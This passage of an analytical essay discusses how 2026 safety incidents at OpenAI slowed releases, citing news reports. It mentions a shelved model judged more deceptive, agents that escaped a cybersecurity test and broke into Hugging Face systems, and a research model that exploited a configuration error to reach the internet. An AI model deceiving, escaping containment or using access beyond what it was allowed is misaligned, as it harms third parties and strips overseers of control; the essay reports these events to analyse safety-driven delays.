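On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal saw the decision as one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving agents could slow the industry, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had a more capable model and chose not to sell it, so this kind of delay does not come from a shortage of breakthroughs.

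OpenAI had also interrupted training twice by then. In July, its agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

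The second pause followed a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and cut off internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

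Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and described it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. The replacement came between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch. The two training pauses together lasted under four weeks. These delays were minor compared with the eight or nine months by which halving software progress delayed a capability in the earlier illustration.

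Competition discourages any single company from holding a model back for long, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. A coordinated slowdown could last much longer. In September, Anthropic's leadership called for slower development, and Sam Altman backed the idea. Developers would have less reason to hold models back if they had better methods for keeping agents to what they are authorised to do. Slower research on those methods could therefore delay products even while models kept getting more capable.
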